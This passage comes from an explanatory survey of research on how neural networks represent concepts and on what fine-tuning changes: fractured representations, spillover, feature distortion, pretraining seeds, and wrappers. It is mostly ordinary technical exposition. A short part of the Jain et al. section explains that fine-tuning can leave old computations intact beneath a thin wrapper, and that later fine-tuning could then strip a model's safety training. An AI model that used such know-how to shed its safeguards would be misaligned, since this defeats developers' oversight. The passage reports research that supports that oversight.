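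Displaying each unit's activations as an image also showed differences inside the networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output layer, and the units before it formed a disorderly patchwork.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, many of these changes had an orderly effect, such as opening the mouth or making one eye wink. In the trained network, they distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. The published examples were selected, but the researchers also released the full set. They found the same contrast in two other pictures, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

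Kumar and colleagues call what the trained network has learned a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles a single concept with several unconnected mechanisms. The network in the earlier addition example would be fractured, because it had a separate rule for each kind of carry. "Entangled" means things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in a generated image also alters the trees behind them. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and keeps separate concepts apart. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations, perhaps even in large models that perform well. Because training also works by changing weights, they expect these representations to make later learning harder.

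Gradient descent may not be the main cause. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, given a fixed picture to reproduce, created much larger networks than the ones people had bred without a target. The order in which features emerge may also matter. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they resembled a skull, so later changes could build on that symmetry.

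Picbreeder also favored networks that responded well to changes. Visitors chose among altered copies, so a network whose copies usually looked like noise would have had few descendants. The network trained by gradient descent faced no such selection, so it is not surprising that randomly changing its weights did more damage.

The comparison shows that two networks can have the same outputs but very different representations. It cannot show that one extrapolates better, because the training data included every pixel in the picture and left no new inputs to test. The networks were also very small, and each learned one image.

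The extension to language models is mostly an argument by analogy. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials, but when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. They take this as evidence that GPT-3 had separate procedures for adding different kinds of object. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it might have merged the procedures, or that it might have seen more training examples while still keeping the procedures separate.

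This makes the hypothesis difficult to test by asking a model questions, because inconsistent answers support it but consistent answers do not count against it. Studies of models' internal computations provide better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that a transformer trained on Othello had learned many narrow rules for updating the board. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares were occupied. Nikankin and colleagues also found in 2024 that language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules that each worked for a limited range of numbers.

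### Facts stored separately for separate tasks

If a language model stored each fact once, it should be able to use that fact in any type of question it knows how to answer. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* with 230 facts, such as countries' capitals and companies' headquarters. They asked about each fact in six formats, including open, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

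The study examined copies of the language model OLMo-3-7B saved at 105 points in its training. Suppose one copy can correctly complete the sentence "The capital of France is" and can generally handle multiple-choice questions. If it stores the fact in one place, it should also pick Paris in a multiple-choice question about France. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this prediction, the model did not yet give the right answer in the new format. For a larger model with 32 billion weights, the figure was 50.3%.

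With other thresholds for what counts as knowing a fact, failure rates ranged from 33.5% to 50.9%. Elhelo and colleagues considered a model competent in a format once it could reliably retrieve a quarter of the facts, so some failures may have occurred because the model handled the format poorly, not because it stored the facts separately.

A second experiment looked for the storage itself. For each combination of a fact and a format, the researchers searched the network for a small set of units that met three conditions:

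- switching the units off made the model fail on that fact in that format;
- restoring their activations recovered the answer after the researchers had replaced the subject of the question with meaningless characters;
- neither intervention had much effect on other facts, or on the same fact in other formats.

They found such sets in all four models they tested, versions of OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 with 7 to 27 billion weights. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off the units for a country's official language in one format reduced accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy in other formats and on other facts fell by at most 8%.

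The search was designed to find units that affected only one format, so it could have missed units that several formats share. Elhelo and colleagues also note that the units they found might not contain the whole fact. The separation was also incomplete, since facts that the model could already produce in its own words usually carried over to other formats better than facts it could only recognise in a multiple-choice question.

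Writing out intermediate steps helped the model overcome the separation between formats. When the researchers switched off the units for one format in Gemma-2-9B, its accuracy on questions about the locations of landmarks fell by 20% to 72% when it answered directly, but only by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. When they instead switched off the units for whichever other format mattered most, accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% for answers after reasoning. The model apparently used these other copies of the fact when it reasoned. A model with fragmented knowledge can therefore still give consistent answers if it can combine the fragments.

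### Sentence patterns mistaken for topics

A model can also learn to rely on something that accompanies the right answer, as the image classifier did with grass and cows. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models do this with grammar. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own sentence template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. For example, they used one sequence only for countries and another only for musical and literary genres.

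They then tested the models with altered prompts, using either the topic's usual template or one from a different topic. The table shows how often the version with 13 billion weights gave the answer to the original question.

| Change to the wording | Usual template | Another topic's template |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
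| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words in a prompt with their antonyms hardly affected the answers, even though it changed the prompt's meaning. For example, a model might still answer "France" when asked "Where is Paris undefined?" Using a template borrowed from another topic cut accuracy by more than half, although the meaning stayed the same. This drop rules out the explanation that the model had just memorised which names go together and ignored the rest of the prompt.

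In an article for MIT News, Zewe illustrates the finding with the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model might also answer "France". But the table shows that random words usually prevented the original answer, so the right sequence of parts of speech was not enough on its own.

Shaib and colleagues had deliberately made each template a perfect predictor of its topic, which templates in ordinary text are not. They also looked for the effect in OLMo-2-7B's actual fine-tuning data. When they replaced words with synonyms in a task of judging the sentiment of tweets, the model was 85% accurate on templates they classed as familiar and 48% accurate on the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%.

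These comparisons are less convincing than the controlled experiment. Shaib and colleagues did not know which examples had appeared with which templates in training, so they classed a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it. A model tends to do better on small variations of prompts it has already answered correctly, whether or not it has linked grammar to topics. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on this data, and they did not test models trained to reason before answering.

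### When training finds a clean algorithm

Gradient descent does not always produce a patchwork. The best-known exception is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 7 = 3. In a 2023 study that Kumar and colleagues discuss, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned to do this. The network represented each number as an angle and added the angles. On the clock, 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Their sum is 450°, the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock.

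The network encoded the angles by their sines and cosines and combined them with standard identities such as

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B.

This single rule applies to every sum. The network also learned the periodic features by itself, whereas Aguilar and colleagues had to supply them before their networks could extrapolate a sine wave.

The network memorised the training sums before it learned this rule. It got new sums wrong at first and began to answer them correctly only much later, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues describe a late clean-up phase in which the network loses the memorised answers and keeps the general algorithm. Weight decay encourages this because the network can use smaller weights to apply one compact rule than to store many separate answers.

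If this happened routinely, a fractured representation might only be a stage that networks pass through. Kumar and colleagues reply that grokking depends on the right amounts of weight decay and data, and that it may be harder when a network is learning many skills at once. Elhelo and colleagues' results also give little sign that fractured representations generally get repaired. They measured how much OLMo-3-7B's success on a fact depended on the particular combination of fact and format, after accounting for how well known the fact was and how easy the format was. This dependence grew during training and accounted for 23% of the variation in the final model.

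Modular addition also has a small, fixed set of possible inputs. The test sums are held out at random from the addition table, so they are inside the support of the training distribution, and every number in them has appeared in other sums. The model would have no learned angle for a number that never appeared in training, as with the unseen symbols in Lazić and colleagues' experiments, so the rule for adding angles could not produce the right answer.

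## The mathematics of what fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes weights that also affect a network's outputs on inputs outside the fine-tuning data. In a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, one can calculate these effects exactly. The calculation shows why fine-tuning on a few examples usually leaves most errors in place and sometimes makes them worse.

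### Correcting a linear model

Suppose the correct output for an input x is w* · x, meaning the sum of each input value times its true weight. Pretraining has left the model with weights w₀ instead. For each fine-tuning example with correct answer y, gradient descent changes the weights by

change in w = learning rate × (y − w · x) × x.

As in Marcus's network, updates are proportional to the input, so the total change is a weighted sum of the fine-tuning inputs. If the data contain no noise, training continues until the model fits every example. Only one set of weights meets both conditions:

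final w = w₀ + P(w* − w₀),

where P keeps the part of a vector that lies in the directions spanned by the fine-tuning inputs and drops the rest. Fine-tuning removes the error in those directions. The error at right angles to all of them stays exactly as it was.

For example, suppose the true weights are (1, 1, 1) and the pretrained weights are (1, 0, 3). The only fine-tuning example is x = (0, 1, 1), with correct answer 2. The pretrained model outputs 3. Training can only change the weights by a multiple of (0, 1, 1), and subtracting half of that vector gives (1, −0.5, 2.5), which fits the example.

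| Input | Correct output | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change in size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 to 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 to 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 to 1.5 |
| (0, 1, −1) | 0 | −3 | −3 | none |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

The second weight was too low and the third was too high, but the example shows only that their sum was too high. Training therefore lowers both by the same amount, which moves the second weight further from its correct value.

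With a single fine-tuning example x, the output for any other input z changes by

(z · x) / (x · x) × (y − w₀ · x).

The first factor measures how much z overlaps with x, and the second is the correction required at x. For z = (0, 1, 0), the overlap is 1/2 and the correction is −1, so the output falls by 0.5. The formula does not contain the correct answer for z, so the change helps only if the output for z should move in the same direction.

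Fine-tuning reduces the squared length of the weight error from 5 to 4.5 in the example, and it can never increase it, because a projection cannot lengthen a vector. Average squared error therefore cannot increase on test inputs spread evenly in all directions, though it can on a test set made up mostly of inputs like (0, 1, 0).

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) treats training on one task after another as a series of such projections. Suppose we now fine-tune the model on (0, 1, 0) alone to correct the new error there. The weights become (1, 1, 2.5), and the output for the first example, (0, 1, 1), is now 3.5, an error of 1.5, which is larger than before any fine-tuning. Alternating between the two examples halves this error each round, so the model eventually learns both, as it would by training on them together. The paper proves that forgetting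 can be arbitrarily severe for some sequences of tasks, but not under two particular orderings.

### Few examples span few directions

In a model with d weights, m fine-tuning examples span at most m of the d weight directions. If the pretrained error points in a random direction, fine-tuning removes m/d of the error's squared length on average. With 1,000 examples and a million weights, that is 0.1%.

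Real errors are not random, and if they lie mainly in directions that many inputs share, a few examples can remove much more of them than they could of random errors. Shared directions also determine how much correcting one output changes others. If two inputs each consist of 1,000 independent random values that average zero, their overlap is typically about 0.03, so correcting one output by 1 changes the other by only about 0.03. If the values are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the brightness of pixels might be, the overlap is about 0.75, and the other output changes by about 0.75. Fine-tuning on one example can therefore shift nearly every output while leaving the weight error unchanged in all but one direction.

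### How fine-tuning distorts features

A network has several layers, and fine-tuning usually changes them all at once. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied what this does to image classifiers in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. (They are a different group from the Kumar and colleagues who compared the skull pictures.) The pretrained layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features. A new last layer, which starts with random weights, then uses the features to choose a class. Researchers can train all the layers, or freeze the pretrained ones and train only the last, which is called linear probing.

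A network with two inputs and one feature shows the difference. Its feature is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, its output is v times the feature, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has found a perfect feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so fine-tuning only needs to set v to 2. The one fine-tuning example is the input (1, 0), with correct output 2.

Linear probing sets v to 2 and gets every input right. Full fine-tuning, starting from v = 0, increases v and b₁ together but leaves b₂ unchanged because its input is zero. When the steps are very small, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, so training stops at b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25, whose product is 2. The network now fits the fine-tuning example, but its output for (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2 because the last layer has adapted to a feature that grew on the fine-tuning data and stayed the same elsewhere.

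Stopping early would not help, because the output for (0, 1) rises from 0 to 1.25 without reaching 2. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect and the last layer starts at random, full fine-tuning has some error outside the span of the training data at every moment of training, while linear probing ends with none. The proof excludes special cases, such as training data at right angles to all the features.

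They then tested deep networks on ten distribution shifts.

| Average accuracy | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap was widest for classifiers trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. Full fine-tuning scored 55.5%, and training only the last layer (linear probing) scored 79.7%. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution test data to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% across the ten shifts, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

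Full fine-tuning did better when the new images closely resembled the training images. On CIFAR-10.1, a dataset collected in much the same way as CIFAR-10, it scored 92.3% against 82.7%. It also did better out of distribution when the pretrained features were poorer, because it could improve them.

A direct measurement modestly supports the proposed mechanism. In one animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is much smaller than in the two-input network, where only one of the two feature weights changed.

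### Training the last layer first

The remedy in the table's bottom row is to train the last layer alone, then all the layers. In the two-input network, the first stage sets v to 2 and leaves no error, so the second stage changes nothing. On the animal dataset, training in this order reduced feature movement to about 0.001, both in and out of distribution.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the method avoids distortion only when the pretrained features are perfect, in which case the second stage is unnecessary. For imperfect features, the evidence for it is experimental. The method addresses distortion caused by adding a random last layer, which is probably less important when fine-tuning a language model to write text, because the model usually keeps its existing output layer.

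### Smaller gains on unusual molecules

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, found a similar gap in chemistry. They took networks pretrained to predict energies and forces from atomic positions and fine-tuned them to predict eight other properties of small molecules. For each property, they held out the 10% of molecules with the rarest values as the out-of-distribution test.

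Compared with training the same network from scratch, fine-tuning the pretrained model JMP-L improved accuracy by an average of 16.9% in distribution and 9.7% on unusual, out-of-distribution molecules. For a second model, DPA-3.1-3M, the gains were 17.8% and 5.6%. Pretraining did not improve predictions of every property of the unusual molecules. The fine-tuned JMP-L was 13.6% worse than the version trained from scratch at predicting how unevenly their electric charge is distributed.

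Linear probing worked poorly here. With DPA-3.1-3M, it improved out-of-distribution accuracy by 7.8% but made in-distribution accuracy 37% worse than training from scratch. Features learned for predicting forces were apparently not enough to predict the new properties.

Zhang and colleagues had more success when they continued the pretraining task during fine-tuning, so the network kept predicting energies and forces while it learned the new property. The gains for DPA-3.1-3M were 17.3% in distribution and 17.1% out of distribution. In terms of the linear model, the extra data span directions that the fine-tuning examples miss, so any damage in those directions now raises the training error. Replacing the organic molecules in the extra data with inorganic materials raised out-of-distribution error by about 20% on the three properties tested, making it higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

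In DPA-3.1-3M, fine-tuning shifted the representations of unusual molecules more than those of ordinary ones (6.54 against 3.75), which does not match Kumar and colleagues' account. The two measurements are not directly comparable, because Kumar and colleagues compared each image's features before and after training, while Zhang and colleagues compared whole distributions of representations. Unusual molecules also contain the same kinds of atoms as ordinary ones, so there is little reason to expect their representations to stay unchanged. Still, fine-tuning can reduce accuracy out of distribution even when the features of unfamiliar inputs change at least as much as those of familiar ones.

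### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

More pretraining can improve a base model but make it perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token copy followed instructions up to 3% less well than the 2.3-trillion-token copy and did about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge.

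All these copies came from a single training run in which the learning rate gradually fell, which might have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained much smaller models separately, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each model, the models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Past some point, the extra damage outweighed the benefit of further pretraining.

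Their theory explains this with a two-layer linear network, in which each feature's strength is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. Pretraining learns the strongest features first. Suppose a feature should have strength s for the pretraining task and t for the new task.

If pretraining has not yet reached the feature, both its weights are near zero. Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so fine-tuning leaves them near zero. The feature's absence then adds s² to the error on the pretraining task. If pretraining has learned the feature, fine-tuning moves its strength from s to t, which adds (t − s)² instead. Learning the feature therefore increases the final error on the pretraining task when

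(t − s)² > s², or t > 2s.

With s = 1 and t = 3, the feature adds 1 to that error if pretraining stopped before the model learned it, and 4 if pretraining continued.

The learned feature also lets the network fit the new task, so stopping early makes the fit worse. Springer and colleagues prove that a penalty on changing the model during fine-tuning delays the damage but makes the network worse at the new task. Lowering the learning rate had a similar trade-off in their experiments. Even when they chose the best learning rate for each new task, the models still eventually got worse at predicting ordinary text after fine-tuning on mathematics or code.

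These experiments did not find the effect in OLMo models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. It might appear in larger models after more pretraining, but the experiments do not show that it does. They measured how much a model loses in fine-tuning, not how far a correction spreads to related cases.

### Why a local correction changes distant outputs

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues ask when fine-tuning a model on a few examples must also change its outputs on another set of inputs. They define this spillover as half the average squared change in those outputs.

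Spillover is consistent with the linear result, in which errors in most directions do not change, because an input can be far from the fine-tuning example without being at right angles to it. In the three-weight model, the input (0, 1000, 1000) is very far from the fine-tuning example (0, 1, 1) but points in the same direction. Fine-tuning changes the output by 1 at the example and by 1,000 at the distant input.

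In a network, two inputs at right angles can also affect each other. When the two-input network trained on (1, 0), its output for (0, 1) rose from 0 to 1.25 because both outputs depend on v. What matters is the overlap between gradients. The gradient at an input lists how much the output would change for a small change in each weight. As long as the weights stay close to their starting values w₀,

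output at x ≈ original output at x + (gradient at x) · (w − w₀).

This is a linear model with gradients in place of inputs, so the projection formula applies to the span of the fine-tuning examples' gradients.

Awasthi and colleagues use this approximation to prove that spillover is at least

c × (γ × r / σ)²,

where c is a constant and

- r is the total size of the errors that fine-tuning corrects;
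- σ is the largest change in the outputs on the fine-tuning examples that a weight change of length 1 can produce;
- γ measures overlap, as the smallest typical change in the other outputs when the weights move a distance of 1 in any direction that the fine-tuning gradients span.

To correct errors of size r, the weights must move a distance of at least about r/σ. Moving that far in those directions changes the other outputs by at least γ times the distance, or about γr/σ. In the three-weight example, with (0, 1, 0) as the other input, r = 1, σ ≈ 1.41 and γ ≈ 0.71, which gives a minimum change of 0.5. That output changed by exactly this amount.

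To test the theory, Awasthi and colleagues trained small models on two groups of inputs, each lying near a six-dimensional flat space within 80 dimensions. They then changed the correct answers for 32 examples from the first group and fine-tuned the models on those examples. When the two spaces had no directions in common, the average squared change in outputs for the second group was 0.0026 in a linear model and 0.0062 in a small network with an attention layer, the main component of a transformer. When the spaces were identical, the changes were 0.1555 and 0.1493.

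In another test, they spread the second group's inputs out around the same centre, which moved them farther from the fine-tuning data, and spillover increased. A penalty on moving the weights reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large. The penalty limits how far the weights move but doesn't necessarily change the direction they move in.

Spillover can be helpful, since the definition counts any change, including a correct one. Mitchell and Bowers's convolutional network benefits from spillover when learning to copy one digit helps it copy the others. If the addition network's three carrying rules use different weights, their gradients overlap little, so correcting one rule barely changes the others. If a shared procedure handles every carry, one correction can improve them all. The network may get worse at sums that share some weights with the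 corrected one but don't use the same procedure.

### Where the linear picture stops applying

The approximation assumes that gradients barely change during fine-tuning, a condition researchers call the lazy regime. It holds when the corrections are small given how quickly the gradients change as the weights move, and when the examples are few and different enough for the model to fit them all easily.

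The two-input network does not meet this condition. At the start, v is 0, so only a change in v would affect either output, and the gradients at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are identical. The linear approximation therefore predicts that fine-tuning on (1, 0) will raise both outputs to 2, the correct value for each. But b₁ grows as soon as v is no longer zero, the gradients become different, and the output at (0, 1) reaches only 1.25. The approximation misses feature distortion entirely here, because distortion is a change in the features themselves.

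Common training methods also differ from what the derivation assumes. The popular optimiser Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, so the total change may not be a weighted sum of gradients. Weight decay shrinks weights even in directions that no training example affects, as it did with the unseen tokens in Lazić and colleagues' experiments. If the labels contain errors, an exact fit reproduces them. The spillover theorem covers only squared error, whereas language models normally train with a loss based on the probability they assign to the next token.

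The theorem also becomes weaker as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. Its measure γ depends on the direction with the least overlap, and more examples add directions in which the overlap might be close to zero. The theorem gives only a minimum for spillover, so spillover could still be large when γ is low.

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that overlapping gradients could explain some odd, broad effects of narrow fine-tuning in language models, such as a model adopting a 19th-century persona after training on archaic names for birds. They tested the idea only on small models with artificial data, and say confirming it in large language models will require more detailed experiments.

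## Fine-tuning experiments on models with known flaws

Two networks can predict their pretraining data almost equally well and still learn very different things from the same fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, showed this with 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. After identical fine-tuning, the best correctly answered half of the questions about new combinations of familiar inputs, and the worst did hardly better than guessing. Because Yang and Park had designed the task, they knew what a good representation would look like and could put one into a poor network to see whether fine-tuning then worked.

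### Similar losses, different results

The pretraining data described 5,175 cities around the world, each identified only by a code. For example, "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728" gives the distance between two cities. The data included seven kinds of geometric statement but never the cities' coordinates, so the network could learn their locations only from these statements.

In the fine-tuning task, the network received four cities and had to give the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct. In every fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, but the test questions mixed the two groups. Pretraining had also mixed the groups freely, so a network with a single accurate map already had the information it needed to answer them.

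The final pretraining losses of the 278 models all fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, even though Yang and Park used each model's highest score from any point in fine-tuning. Always answering with the most common angle would score 10%. Yang and Park counted a model as generalising only if it scored above 20.5%, slightly more than the best result from models whose pretraining had never related the two groups. Of the 278 models, 216 fell short. Yet the median model got 89% of new questions right when all four cities came from the same group, so a test on familiar combinations would have suggested that fine-tuning had succeeded.

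Models with lower pretraining loss did somewhat better on mixed questions, but choosing a model by its loss would not have helped much. Of the fifteen models that scored 30% or more, only two were among the 27 with the lowest loss, and a random choice of 27 would have included one or two. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues' network predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly but could not learn the force behind them.

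Chance during fine-tuning mattered less than chance during pretraining. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variation in the results. Neither the initial weights nor the data order was enough on its own to explain a good result. Yang and Park took the initial weights and data orders of ten seeds and trained new models with every other pairing. A seed's original score did not predict how well its initial weights worked with a different data order, or how well its data order worked with different weights.

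### Putting in a better representation

To find out whether the representation causes the difference, Yang and Park supplied a correct one. They converted each city's true coordinates into a list of 128 numbers and added it to the network's activations for that city, in every layer after the first, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Average accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 17%. The improvement therefore came from the correct geometry and not from giving each city its own label. (This experiment used a separate version of the task and training, so its figures are comparable only with each other.)

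When Yang and Park removed the coordinates at test time, accuracy fell to chance or below. The network had relied on the coordinates it was given instead of learning to derive its own. As in Aguilar and colleagues' experiment with ready-made sines and cosines, the researchers had supplied the right features.

A network can also take its representation from another network that learned one by ordinary training. Yang and Park did this by adding a term to the training loss,

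extra loss = squared distance between the two networks' layer-5 activations on the same text,

which pulls the activations of the poor network towards those of a good one, called the teacher. The poor network first trained on ordinary pretraining text with this extra term, then learned the new task with the term still in place. For comparison, they trained other copies to match the teacher's outputs, meaning the probabilities it gives to each possible next token.

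| Accuracy on mixed questions | First poor model | Second poor model | Model pretrained on separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| After copying the teacher's outputs | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| After copying the teacher's representation | 28.0% | 27.1% | 32.0% |

Training the poor models to copy the teacher's outputs failed, even though it raised their agreement with the teacher on the most probable next token from 81% to 83% or 84%. They had agreed on most of the text from the start, so the teacher's outputs probably contained little information about how its map differed from theirs. Extra pretraining without a teacher did not help either.

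The repair was modest, since the improved models still got more than two-thirds of the mixed questions wrong. It also depended on keeping the extra term in place. When Yang and Park removed the term before fine-tuning, the first model reached 20% and then dropped back to 13%, so ordinary fine-tuning apparently undid part of the improvement.

### Supplying the missing relations later

The last column of the table covers models that Yang and Park deliberately built with a flaw. No pretraining statement related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, so the models learned a separate map for each group, and their data contained little information about how the two maps fit together. Similarly, someone who knew only the distances within each of two countries could draw both accurately but would not know how far apart to place them.

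To supply the missing relations, Yang and Park trained such models further on all seven kinds of statement, now with cities from both groups together, before teaching them the angle task. None of the 25 runs exceeded the 20.5% threshold. The two maps blurred into each other but did not merge into one. Mixing in general pretraining data during fine-tuning made no difference.

The 25 runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from only five pretrained models, each fine-tuned with five seeds. About 78% of the ordinary models also stayed below the threshold, so if the fine-tuning seed made no difference, five ordinary models would all stay below it about 29% of the time (0.78⁵). The maps are better evidence, since they remained distinct after the extra training. Copying a teacher's representation did bring the two groups together, so the architecture could hold a joint map, but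 ordinary training on the missing relations had not produced one.

### A penalty on changing the representation

A model with a poor map could still fit the fine-tuning data because training reshaped its representation to suit that data. To limit this, Yang and Park used the same extra loss term but set its target to the network's own recent activations, which they updated at intervals, so the representation could change only slowly.

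Under this penalty, most models with poor representations failed to learn the angle task. Accuracy on questions within a single group, which had been near 89% for most models, now ranged from 10% to 86%, and models that did well on these questions also tended to do well on mixed ones. Within-group accuracy separated the models that generalised from those that did not with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95. Researchers can therefore use the penalty to detect a poor representation without any examples of the cases on which the model will fail.

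It is less useful as a repair. In one comparison, a poor model scored between 6% and 9% on mixed questions with or without the penalty. A strong penalty that tied two good models to their original representations made them generalise worse. It reduced forgetting of the pretraining tasks in only one of the four models Yang and Park tested for this.

When the researchers copied the representation of each of 274 teacher models into the same poor model, the poor model's final accuracy rose with the accuracy the teacher had reached under the penalty (a correlation of 0.70). In a smaller test with 29 teachers, those that were more accurate after ordinary fine-tuning did not produce larger gains. Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning is a poor measure of how good the representation was beforehand, because it depends partly on how much the training damages the representation.

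### A check on language models

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of language models. They used two sizes, each available in ten versions that differ only in their random seeds. The training text for the new task gave the home cities of 400 invented people and the countries those cities were in. It also included questions about which country a person lived in, but only for 240 of the people. The test covered the other 160, for whom the model had to combine two facts it had learned separately.

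The weakest of the ten models with 160 million weights scored 22.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Pulling its layer-10 activations towards their original values raised this to 25.6%, and pulling them towards those of a strong model raised it to 40.3%. Both conditions constrained the activations, so the 14.7-point difference between them is the best estimate of what the strong model's representation contributed.

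Models with 410 million weights gave similar results. At layers 20 and 22 of 24, every run with a teacher beat every run without one in 22 of 24 combinations of settings. Yang and Park had earlier tried layers 8 and 12 with a stronger pull towards the teacher and found no benefit. One of those tests reached 28%, against 40% for the control. The method evidently depends on choosing the right layers and not pulling too hard.

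The study is a preprint about small models, and its strongest results come from an artificial world. It also does not establish what makes a representation good. Simple geometric measurements of the pretrained maps barely predicted how well a model would fine-tune. The most informative measurement was how easily a linear formula could recover the correct angle from a model's activations before fine-tuning, but the top tenth of models by this measure included only seven of the fifteen that fine-tuned best.

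### A thin layer over the old computation

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had earlier studied what happens to an old computation when fine-tuning appears to replace it. They pretrained transformers on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the number of a's and 0.1% for the number of b's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a.

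Such data allow a shortcut. To count the b's in a string with four a's and five b's, the model can count the a's and add 1. This gives the right answer for every training example, but it gives 5 for a string with four a's and two b's. The fine-tuned models did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. When b had made up 30% of the counting examples in pretraining, models learned to count b correctly even if most of the fine-tuning strings allowed the shortcut, as long as some did not.

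Jain and colleagues call the change a wrapper, meaning a small transformation on top of an old computation that otherwise continues to run. They found several signs of one in the models that had rarely counted b:

- After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons made the model count a's again, and it got worse at the new task.
- A linear formula could still recover the number of a's from the activations.
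- Training the model to count a's again took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had learned only to count b.

The same happened when Jain and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove an ability. They trained small language models on children's stories, some with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to write stories without twists. The most effective version of this fine-tuning reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as a model that had never trained on twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the share was 56% in the model that had previously learned to write them and 31% in the other. After 3,000 steps, the shares were similar (75% and 81%).

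A wrapper can help when the old computation is correct, which may be why Zhao and colleagues' models needed so few examples to learn a new pair of operations. But if the old computation is the problem, a wrapper hides it, and later fine-tuning on something else may bring it back. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety training this way.

Fine-tuning sometimes changed the old computation. In one group of models, Jain and colleagues wrote the counting program directly into the weights, so they could see which letters the model attended to. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data changed this attention pattern, but with the shortcut, the model kept attending to the old letter.

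### Misleading cues that survive clean data

A developer who knows that a model relies on a misleading cue might fine-tune it on data without the cue. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues tested this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), using CIFAR-10 photographs. They added a small box to 60% of the training images in a position that depended on the class, so a box in one place always meant "plane" and a box in another always meant "cat". They trained a classifier on these images, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images with no boxes.

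They then tested the classifier on four kinds of image. In the last kind, they replaced the photograph with one from another class and left the box where it was. A high score on these images means that the classifier relies on the box and not on the photograph.

| Accuracy after fine-tuning | No box | Box in its usual place | Box in a random place | Photograph swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
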